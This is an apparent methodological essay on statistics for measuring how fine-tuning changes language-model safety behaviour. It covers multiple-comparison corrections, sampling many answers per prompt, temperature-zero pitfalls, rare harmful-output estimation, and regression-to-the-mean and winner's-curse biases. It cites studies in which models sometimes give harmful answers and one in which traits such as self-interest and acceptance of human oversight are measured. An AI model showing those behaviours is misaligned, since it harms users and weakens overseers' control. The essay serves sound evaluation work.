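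That bias matters if the prompt of interest is an exception. When the other prompts have improved, a hierarchical model tends to estimate some improvement for a prompt that stayed the same, and it will understate the decline on one that got worse. A developer looking for rare but serious failures should therefore also examine each prompt's own counts.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Multiple comparisons are a much bigger problem with hundreds of prompts than with a few behaviours. At the 5% level, tests on an unchanged model would give about 20 false flags on 400 prompts and 100 on Cacioli's 2,000 questions. Cacioli reports no correction for this.

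The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%. With 400 prompts, each p-value must be below 0.000125. If the developer has ten answers per prompt, only a near-total reversal can be flagged, such as a prompt going from no failures to nine or ten. The correction would suit a developer who intends to claim that a particular prompt has become unsafe.

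The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the expected share of false flags among all the flags instead of the chance of a single one. The developer sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{n}\times 0.05$$

and flags that prompt and all those before it. In the standard case of independent tests, no more than 5% of the flags should be false on average. This suits a developer who wants a list of transcripts to read and can tolerate a few mistakes.

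The Qwen results would pass this test easily. At least 280 questions moved by nine or ten answers, and Fisher's test gives each of them a p-value of about 0.0001 or less, well below the limit of 0.007 for the 280th smallest p-value among 2,000. Cacioli's conclusion that many questions changed in each direction therefore does not depend on the faulty cut-off, although the exact number does.

Detecting the effect of a mild fine-tune requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 72% on one prompt, the developer would need about 70 answers before training and 70 after. The Bonferroni correction for 400 prompts raises that to about 200 each time. For a drop from 50% to 40%, the developer would need about 385 each time even without the correction.

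## The case for sampling many answers per prompt

The case for sampling many answers per prompt is that much of the apparent change in a before-and-after evaluation is generation noise, which a developer can average away without writing new prompts or training another model. Judging the change on a single prompt takes hundreds of answers, but ten per prompt can be enough to estimate the average change across prompts.

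### What K answers do to the error

A change score is the true change plus one error from each test, and averaging $K$ answers divides the variance of each error by $K$. In the notation of Miller's sample-size formula, where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true changes and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the average variances within a prompt, the standard error of the average change is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{before}} + \sigma^2_{\text{after}}}{K}\right)}$$

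For an unchanged model in the 400-prompt example, ten answers per prompt lower the standard error from 2.5 points to $\sqrt{0.025/400}$, or 0.8 points. The minimum detectable change falls from 7 points to 2.2. How far the error can fall depends on how much the true changes differ between prompts:

| Standard error, in points | Model unchanged | Every rate cut by a fifth | Rates reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
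| 1 answer per prompt | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| 5 answers | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.86 |
| 10 answers | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.69 |
| 100 answers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| Unlimited answers | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Averaging over many answers per prompt helps a before-and-after difference much more than it helps a single score. Miller advises that extra answers have little effect once the remaining generation noise is small compared with the variance between prompts. In the example, averaging can remove at most two thirds of the variance of one model's score. Subtracting the two scores removes the stable differences between prompts, which leaves generation noise as 99% of the variance of the change, so averaging can remove up to 99% of it. Ten answers per prompt are enough for a leaderboard score, but a developer measuring the effect of a mild fine-tune can still gain from increasing that to a hundred.

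The benefit is smaller if the two models are less alike. For 198 questions and two models whose true scores correlate at 0.5, Miller calculates that ten answers instead of one reduce the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (With the correct variance for that correlation, the figures are 12.8 and 6.8.)

The developer should average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the standard error across prompts. In the reshuffled case, treating ten answers to each of 400 prompts as answers to 4,000 separate prompts would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 1.7.

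### How noisy real tests are

In a December 2025 study, since revised, Wang measured how large these sources of noise are in practice. Wang calls the variation between answers to one question *prediction noise*, and the variation from drawing one set of questions instead of another *data noise*. For a paired comparison, prediction noise corresponds to $\sigma^2_{\text{before}} + \sigma^2_{\text{after}}$ and data noise to $\omega^2$. Wang calculated the total noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, and separated the two parts wherever the data included several answers per question.

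At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, paired prediction noise (from sampling answers) usually exceeded paired data noise (from the choice of questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 questions, so two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

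The case in Wang's paper that is closest to fine-tuning is a pair of training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their data standard error was about a sixth of their prediction standard error, compared with about a tenth in the 400-prompt example. With one answer per question, the better run was ahead by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5, close to the 3.8 expected if all the noise came from sampling. However, the result then describes an average of five checkpoints, and a developer releases only one.

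A developer can estimate $\omega^2$ for a particular test by taking the variance of the change scores and subtracting the estimated within-prompt variances divided by $K$. The subtraction corrects for the noise that remains after averaging. In the example, the ten-answer change scores have a variance of 0.027, about eleven times the true $\omega^2$ of 0.0025. When Wang omitted the correction with five answers per question on MATH500, the estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

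Running the whole test five times and taking the spread of the five averages is a common but imprecise way to measure generation noise. Wang simulated this method for 100 yes-or-no questions and found that its estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread of answers within each question.

Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ in alignment tests. Wang also warns that any difference, however small, becomes significant with enough answers. With 1,000 answers to each of the 400 prompts, a uniform change of a quarter of a point would be about three standard errors from zero. The developer therefore has to decide separately how large a change matters.

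The average failure rate is the right measure for users who ask once, but it can be misleading about the risk from an attacker who keeps asking. If training cuts a prompt's failure rate from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries falls only from 89% to 65%.

### How unstable refusals are

Larsen's study provides the best evidence on generation noise in safety tests. It collected 70,080 answers from four models, using twenty combinations of temperature and seed (four temperatures, five seeds), and the verdict changed at least once on 18–28% of harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority verdict of all twenty answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three answers and 97.8% for ten. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, one answer matched the majority of five only 90.3% of the time.

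These percentages slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because the majority verdict includes the answers being checked. A majority verdict is also too coarse for a before-and-after comparison, because a prompt whose failure rate falls from 40% to 10% gets a verdict of "safe" both times.

The share of prompts that ever changed also overstates how much two runs would differ, because twenty settings give a prompt many chances to change. At temperature 1.0, the most common verdict made up an average of 94.2% of a prompt's five answers. That implies two single-answer runs would disagree on roughly one prompt in ten, compared with one in four in the 400-prompt example. Larsen's models refused most of the prompts almost every time, and much of the instability came from a few topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about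 self-harm were.

Some of the instability came from the grading. Larsen had two grader models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label about 35,000 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). In the most common disagreement, Llama labelled an answer a refusal and Claude labelled it partial compliance. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both graders agreed, the share of prompts with a changed verdict fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This fall measures grader error only roughly, because graders are also more likely to disagree about borderline answers from a model whose behavior really does vary.

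Merging partial compliance with one of the other labels had a similar effect. The average share of prompts whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% when it counted as safe. More than one prompt in ten still received both safe and unsafe answers. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may answer more consistently.

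### Why temperature zero is no cure

Setting the temperature to zero to remove generation noise changes what the test measures. If a prompt's failure rate is 51% before training and 49% after it, the most likely answer may switch from harmful to safe, making a two-point drop look as if training eliminated the failure. If the rate falls from 45% to 5%, the answer is safe both times and the test misses a large improvement.

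Suppose that at temperature zero the model always shows whichever behaviour is more common. This is exact if the first token determines the behaviour, but only approximate for long answers. In the 400-prompt example, 73 prompts would then fail before training and 45 after. The measured failure rate would fall from 18% to 11%, a drop of 7 points instead of 5. The whole drop would come from the 28 prompts that started with failure rates between 50% and 62.5%.

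This drop would be easier to detect than the real drop is with one sampled answer per prompt, which helps explain why developers like temperature-zero tests. But another intervention could halve every failure rate below 50% and leave the rest unchanged. A temperature-zero test would then show no change, even though the average failure rate would fall by 6.25 points.

Researchers have seen such errors in tests of unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular information. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that ordinary sampling recovered most or all of the information that models seemed to have forgotten at temperature zero. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning still used temperature zero.

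Lowering the temperature may not make the scores more precise. Miller shows that if failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling more answers per prompt cannot reduce that variance. Wang found the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

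Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Larsen ran each prompt five times at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times on 73% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 18%. The variation probably comes from small rounding differences in parallel arithmetic. Some models no longer allow temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Testing at temperature zero still makes sense for a model that will run at that setting.

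### Reading the probabilities directly

If the model's first token is its whole answer, as in a multiple-choice or yes-or-no test, the developer can skip sampling and read the failure rate directly from the model's probability for the bad answer. Miller recommends this method where possible because it removes generation noise completely. It is equivalent to the bottom row of the first table, so the standard error for the intervention in the example would be 0.25 points.

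The method does not suit most alignment tests. The probability that a reply starts with "I can't" is different from the probability that it is safe, because a model can refuse in many ways, and can also begin with a warning and then help. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the developer would still need to sample several chains of reasoning and average over them. Companies may also withhold the probabilities. According to an error message quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support them, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

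### More prompts or more answers

Suppose the developer can afford $B$ answers from each model. With $n$ prompts, that allows $K = B/n$ answers per prompt, and the variance of the average change becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{before}} + \sigma^2_{\text{after}}}{B}$$

The first term shrinks with every new prompt, while the second depends only on the total number of answers. If good prompts cost nothing, it is therefore best to use as many as possible and sample one answer to each. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar rule for evaluations that use grader models.

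| 4,000 answers per model | Standard error, every rate cut by a fifth | Standard error, rates reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.79 points | 0.92 points |
| 400 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.82 points | 1.69 points |
| 40 prompts, 100 answers each | 1.11 points | 4.81 points |

For the mild, uniform intervention, 400 prompts are almost as good as 4,000. For the reshuffled rates, using fewer prompts is expensive.

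In practice someone has to write and check each prompt. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as one more answer from each of the two models, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{before}} + \sigma^2_{\text{after}}}{\omega^2}}$$

In the example, the fraction is $0.245/0.0025 = 98$. The best number of answers is about 10 if $c = 1$ and about 31 if $c = 10$. With reshuffled rates, the best numbers are about 2 and 5, respectively. A developer who does not know $\omega^2$ can estimate it from a small pilot or from the results of earlier fine-tunes.

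Repeated answers also show how precise a result is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered a fixed set of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator can't tell whether they agree from one run. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and a random quarter of them twice. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower 95% intervals than choosing the same number of runs at random, and the median interval was 30.6% narrower. The intervals apply only to the score on those planned runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

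Some prompts need more answers than others. *Position* (2025) suggests sampling a few answers to every prompt, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to each prompt's estimated standard deviation, a method called Neyman allocation. In the before test of the 400-prompt example, perfect allocation would reduce the generation variance by only 19%. In safety tests, the method could also miss rare failures, because a prompt whose first few answers are all safe has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more answers.

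Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose each new answer by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty. They estimated the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, which benefits more from this approach than an average does. They needed 43–44% fewer answers on two tests of AI agents and over 50% fewer on a comparison of two chatbots. The approach saved few answers on a set of 100 harmful prompts, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

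### Behaviours too rare to see

A test without a single failure still limits how high the failure rate can be. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $m$ independent answers is $(1-p)^m$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

This is the rule of three, which *Bellman Language Models* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 answers without a failure. The developer has to fix this number in advance, because checking after every answer and stopping when the result looks good makes the 95% only approximate. If there were failures, Scholten and colleagues use the exact binomial bound instead, which is about 0.47% for one failure in 1,000 answers.

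What the bound covers depends on the claim. Suppose the developer collects ten answers to each of 400 prompts and sees no failures:

| Claim | Independent units | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular prompt | 10 answers | 26% |
| Average over these 400 prompts | 4,000 answers | 0.075% |
| Average over all requests of this kind | 400 prompts | 0.75% |

The last bound allows for the worst case, in which a few untested prompts fail every time. It holds only if the 400 prompts are a random sample of such requests.

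Showing that training reduced a rare behaviour takes even more data. With equal numbers of answers before and after, five failures before and none after are not quite significant, so the developer needs at least six failures before training. If the original rate was 0.1%, the developer would need about 6,000 answers from each model to expect six failures from the original, and the trained model would have to produce none.

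Rare failures seem to occur on many prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

With that many answers, even a very accurate grader could produce such a result through its errors. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe prompts would show at least one failure. But the same grader found failures on only 17.9% of prompts for another model, Olmo 3 7B. If the grader's error rate was the same for both models, it was at most about one in 50,000, far too low to explain the 74%.

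Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate rare failures, called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled $m$ answers from that version, and weighted each one by how likely it was under the original model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $h(x_j)$ is 1 if answer $x_j$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and a before-and-after comparison would need an estimate for each model.

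### Errors that extra answers leave in place

More answers to the same prompts cannot make up for having too few prompts. If an intervention reshuffles the failure rates as in the tables above, the standard error with eight prompts cannot fall below $30/\sqrt{8}$, or 10.6 points. Even rewording a prompt can change its failure rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen 2.5 7B's estimated failure rate was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Adding rewordings to the test would reveal such differences, provided the developer uses clustered standard errors.

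Sampling more answers does not average out variation between training runs either. Suppose the average failure rate varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the 400-prompt example, the standard error for a claim about the training method is then 3.2 points with one answer per prompt and 2.2 with ten, and it cannot fall below 2 however many answers are sampled.

Sampling many answers per prompt also doesn't correct a biased choice of prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts that failed a one-answer test, regression to the mean produces a false improvement, and sampling 1,000 answers to each prompt after training only makes that improvement look more certain.

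## What happens when prompts are chosen for their first result

All of these methods can mislead if the first results decided what the developer tested next. Developers often choose this way, usually for sensible reasons. For example, they keep the prompts that the model failed because they want to fix them, keep the checkpoint with the best score, or follow up the trait that changed the most. But an extreme first result usually contains some luck, which does not carry over to the next test.

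### From Galton to Campbell and Kenny

Regression to the mean got its name from a study of height. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared more than 900 adult children with their parents. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) reports that when Galton selected families with tall parents, the children were on average shorter than their parents, and when he selected families with short parents, the children were on average taller.

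Senn's *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011) points out that tall children also have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are, so heredity cannot explain this effect. Senn also simulated 1,000 untreated people whose blood pressure averaged about 90 on two occasions. At the first reading, 285 of them were above 95. A clinic that called back only those 285 would see their average fall by more than 2 points without any treatment, and would miss the people whose readings had risen above 95 in the meantime.

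*Primer on Regression Artifacts* (Kenny, 1999), which summarizes Kenny's book with the psychologist Donald Campbell on regression to the mean, suggests that perhaps as many as 40% of people classified as extreme, such as gifted children or patients in need of surgery, are not really extreme. It also warns that people often intervene just when a measurement is at its worst. A developer can make this mistake even if it keeps every prompt. Suppose the developer tests an unchanged model on the 400 prompts every week, with one answer each, and starts safety training whenever the failure rate reaches 28%. Chance alone will trigger training about one week in twenty, and the failure rate on the next test will be more than three points lower on average, even if the training does nothing.

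Computer scientists have also known about the problem for decades. Cohen (1995), in *Regression Effects*, imagines a Dr. X who runs a program on 100 problems, modifies it, and saves money by testing the new version on only the ten problems with the lowest scores. Those scores ranged from 0 to 6, so almost any change would be an increase.

### Keeping only the failed prompts

Suppose the developer in the 400-prompt example keeps only the 100 or so prompts that failed a one-answer test, and the training changes nothing. The failure rate on these prompts still drops from 100% to 50%, a change of ten standard errors in a paired comparison. Results on these prompts can't get worse because they all failed the first time, and the developer has discarded the other 300 or so prompts, whose new failures would have offset the new passes.

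The drop is so large because a single failure is weak evidence that a prompt fails often. The true failure rates of the 100 failed prompts are spread symmetrically around 50%, so about half of them pass more often than they fail. About one in five has a failure rate below the overall average of 25%.

A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning damages safety might make the opposite choice and test only the harmful requests that the original model refused. This makes a harmless fine-tune look dangerous. In the example, failures on those prompts would rise by 17 points even if the model did not change.

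| Prompts kept | Number | First test | Retest of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 25% | 25% |
| Failed their only answer | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Passed their only answer | 300 | 0% | 17% |
| Failed at least five answers in ten | 91 | 68% | 61% |
| Failed at least one answer in ten | 265 | 38% | 36% |

Collecting more answers per prompt in the first test makes the false change much smaller, because chance affects each prompt's result less, but it never removes the false change entirely. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5,694 safety prompts five times each, and 4,923 of them showed no failures. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those apparently safe prompts (16%) failed at least once. The share of unsafe answers over the whole set was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%.

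If the training does work, selection exaggerates its effect. If training cut every prompt's failure rate by a fifth, the 100 prompts that failed at first would then fail 40% of the time, an apparent improvement of 60 points. Fifty of those points are regression to the mean, and ten are the effect of training. That ten-point effect is twice the average over all 400 prompts, because cutting a higher failure rate by a fifth removes more points. Even an estimate that corrects perfectly for regression to the mean therefore describes only the kind of prompt that the developer selected.

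### An exam made of the base model's failures

A training experiment from November 2026 shows how large the distortion can be. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) tested the same models on an exam built from the original model's failures and on a fresh exam. The experiment concerned capability, not alignment. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to predict what short Lua programs would print. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote new programs, an interpreter supplied the correct outputs, and Schröder retrained the base model on the programs the current model had got wrong at least once. Schröder ran the procedure four times with different seeds.

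The first exam had 889 programs that the base model had failed to predict in all four of its sampled attempts. Each model took the exam once at temperature zero. The base model got 12 items right, and the four new models, after one round of training, got between 92 and 131 right. Schröder compared each new model with the base model using a sign test, which assumes that, without real improvement, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Each new model gained between 82 and 121 items and lost at most three, which gave p-values between about $10^{-22}$ and $10^{-34}$. In an earlier version of the experiment on the same exam, the largest first-round p-value was about $3 \times 10^{-18}$.

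The sign test's assumption could not hold on this exam, because only 12 of the base model's answers were right and could become wrong. Schröder had also used the exam throughout the search for a working design, so Schröder tested the models again on a new exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the base model's answers. The base model got 194 of them right, or 8.3%.

| Average gain over the previous round | Exam of base-model failures | Fresh exam |
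|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Round 2 | 6.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Round 3 | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |

The first-round gain on the fresh exam had a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.3 points, so it could easily be zero. Within that exam, accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the items that the base model had answered and rose by 3.8 points on the items it had missed. The two changes almost cancel because the groups differ so much in size:

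$$194 \times 0.371 \approx 72 \text{ lost}, \qquad 2{,}146 \times 0.038 \approx 82 \text{ won}, \qquad \frac{82-72}{2{,}340} \approx 0.4\%$$

An exam made only of the missed items would have recorded the 82 gains and none of the 72 losses.

Schröder concludes that the first-round gain on the old exam was largely due to selection. That is reasonable, but selection may not explain the whole gain, since scores on missed items rose by almost 12 points on the old exam and by less than 4 on the new one. The exams also covered different material, with 25 program templates in the old one and 78 in the new one. Repeated use of the old exam may also have tailored the training procedure to it.

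The later gains were real. By the third round, the models correctly answered 16.7% of the fresh exam, or about 391 items. The base model had missed about 255 of those and had correctly answered the other 136 or so. Because the base model had originally answered 194 items correctly, a researcher who retested only those items would have reported a 30-point drop, from 100% to about 70%, even though accuracy on the full exam had doubled.

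### Why repeatable answers do not prevent it

Regression to the mean requires chance, and it is not obvious where chance entered Schröder's exams. The models answered at temperature zero, and when Schröder ran the base model twice on each exam, every item gave the same result both times. There was no generation noise, so retesting the same model would show a reliability of 1 and no regression.

Chance affected which items this particular model got right. On a borderline item, a slight difference in the weights can decide whether the most likely answer is correct. Any fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, flipping some of these items from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even Schröder's retraining on identical data with a new seed changed many individual results. If an exam includes only items that the base model missed, the borderline ones can flip only from wrong to right.

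The size of this effect follows from the fresh exam. After one round, a model answered 62.9% of the items that the base model had answered and 3.8% of those it had missed. The difference, 0.59, takes the place of reliability in the retest rule. A new model that was no better than the base model on average would therefore be expected to answer

$$8.3\% \times (1 - 0.59) \approx 3.4\%$$

of the missed items. Nearly all of the 3.8-point rise would have appeared without any overall improvement.

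A null test on two runs of the base model would not reveal this problem, and sampling more answers would not remove it. With 1,000 answers per prompt, a developer would know almost exactly which prompts the original model fails most often. But some of those high failure rates are specific to that one set of weights, and they would tend to fall even after a fine-tune that had no effect on average.

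### Keeping the best of several candidates

Developers also select when they train several models and keep the one that scores best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much this overstates the improvement. Suppose a developer compares $K$ candidates with the original model on the same items. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

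Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain and $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error. All candidates share the error $c$ because the developer compares each of them with the same score for the original model. Suppose the true gains and the candidates' own errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$ respectively. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ around their average.

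The best of $K$ candidates lies on average $\kappa_K$ of these standard deviations above that average, where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead is real, for the same reason that reliability limits how much of a prompt's extreme score survives a retest. The remaining share is luck:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \frac{\kappa_K\,e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

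The shared error does not appear because it averages zero on a fresh set of items.

In the 400-prompt example with one answer per prompt, the error in a single checkpoint's measured failure rate is about 1.8 points. If the true failure rates of four checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking one will seem about 1.6 points better than it is. With sixteen checkpoints, the overstatement is 2.7 points, more than half the real effect in the example. With four checkpoints and ten answers per prompt, the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

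Accepting a change only if it seems to help adds to the overstatement. Suppose a developer tests a single candidate that is truly worse than the original by one standard error. Its measured gain is correct on average. But if the developer keeps it only when the measured gain is positive, the measurement overstates its gain by an average of 1.53 standard errors in the cases where it is kept. In those cases, the harmful change is recorded as an improvement of about half a standard error on average.

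Hu and Tang tested this with language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of selection items, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying messages to a bank, and solving school maths problems. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out items. In the preregistered study, with eight seeds in each of four settings, runs that used 16 selection items ended with selection scores 13–20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1–5 points.

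These candidates were all prompt rewrites, and the models' weights stayed the same. The formula applies to checkpoints too, but the size of the gap depends on how much the candidates differ and how noisy the test is. Hu and Tang's loops were also an extreme case, because they kept reusing the same few items. For changes adopted in the first generation with 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 predicted after allowing for the acceptance rule. The predictions matched much less closely in individual settings, and the formula does not cover the further inflation from reusing the items.

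The inflated scores could show gains even when there was no progress. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the questions and did not change on the messages.

Researchers who measure several traits can make the same mistake by following up on the largest change. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest dropped by 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30, and acceptance of human oversight dropped by about 16. Kaplan picked those two traits for the main study because they had changed the most, and wrote 30 new questions for each. On the new questions, self-interest dropped by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17, and acceptance of oversight by about 3.

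Kaplan expected some shrinkage for this reason. The first interval for self-interest implies a standard error of about 6 points. If all seven traits had that much error and had truly moved by the same amount, the largest measured change would overstate the true change by about 8 points. Real differences between the traits would make the overstatement smaller, so the observed reduction of 6 points fits well. That reduction proves little alone, since the new estimate of 12 was already inside the first interval, but the larger reduction for oversight supports the same explanation. The new questions also confirmed that the effect on self-interest was real.

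### Which remedy repairs which selection

A developer who has not yet run the after test can avoid the problem by retesting every prompt. If that costs too much, Cohen recommends ranking the prompts by their first score and retesting every tenth one, so that the smaller set still includes high, middling and low scores. If the developer has already made the selection, the right remedy depends on what they selected.

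| Remedy | Prompts picked from sampled answers | Prompts picked from repeatable answers | Best checkpoint or largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second baseline run | Removes the sampling luck | No help | No help alone, because the winner's score is inflated too |
| Fresh prompts | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Control fine-tune | Repairs it | Repairs it | Only if the developer picks the best control in the same way |
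| Shrinkage | Repairs it if the reliability is right | Needs reliability across retrained models | Corrects one choice on average, but not repeated reuse |

The second baseline run takes the least work. The developer discards the scores used to select the 100 failed prompts, tests the original model on those prompts again, and finds a failure rate of about 50%. If training then lowers the rate to 40%, the estimated effect is the correct ten points. With one answer per prompt, this estimate has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the evaluation would often fail to detect the effect. Ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error to 2.0 points.

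At temperature zero, a second baseline run only repeats the first, so the developer needs a control fine-tune, trained the same way but without the ingredient under test. The developer tests both fine-tuned models on the prompts the original model failed. Both benefit equally from regression to the mean, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of the ingredient. Senn makes the same argument about drug trials, where patients enter because of an extreme reading, but the treated and placebo groups regress alike. When the developer trained on only some of the topics, ANCOVA uses a similar comparison.

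The selection has to be neutral between the two models. If the developer picked the prompts that the control model failed, regression to the mean would favour the treated model. A control also cannot correct for picking a trait because the treated and control models differed most on it, since chance then inflates the difference itself.

Testing both models on fresh prompts corrects for all three kinds of selection. *Limitations of the pre-post design* identifies two conditions for regression to the mean, an imperfectly reliable measure and the use of that measure both to select cases and to assess their progress. Fresh prompts remove the second condition. The developer can still test hard cases by writing new prompts on the topics where the first failures clustered, much as Kaplan did with traits.

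Scoring prompts on a small set of fresh items removes the bias, but the results can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each loop on 64 items that the loop had never used, which took about a tenth of the loop's resources. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

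Shrinkage requires no new answers if the developer already knows the reliability. The retest rule predicts that the 100 failed prompts will fail 50% of the time on a second test, so an after score of 40% again implies a ten-point effect. But the estimated effect depends heavily on the reliability, which is 1/3 here. A developer who assumed 0.5 would predict 62.5% and report an effect of 22.5 points, while one who assumed 0.2 would predict 40% and report no effect. The developer can't estimate the reliability from a single run with one answer per prompt, and so would need a second run anyway.

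In Hu and Tang's data, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 selection items, but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in particular settings. Kenny and Campbell's *A Primer on Regression Artifacts* also discusses cases in which a correction creates a problem instead of solving one. Correcting twice can do this. If the developer had already run a second baseline and then shrank its 50% failure rate towards the overall average of 25%, the predicted rate would be 33%, and a training method that lowered failures from 50% to 40% would appear to have raised them by 7 points.

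## Separating the intervention from the training run

A control fine-tune cannot separate the effect of an ingredient from chance variation between training runs. This does not matter to a developer deciding whether to release one particular model, who needs to know only how that model behaves and can find out with enough prompts and answers. A researcher who recommends a training method is also making a claim about models that nobody has trained yet, so must count the differences between runs as error.

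### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose the developer trains $R$ models with the ingredient and $R$ without it, changing the random seed each time. All of them answer the same $n$ prompts $K$ times each. If the runs are independent, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{2\gamma^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{RK}\right)$$

$\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the average failure rate across runs on the same data. Inside the brackets, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the method's true effect across prompts, $\gamma^2$ is the variance from seed effects that are independent across prompts, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within a prompt. Adding prompts shrinks everything in the brackets but doesn't change the first term.

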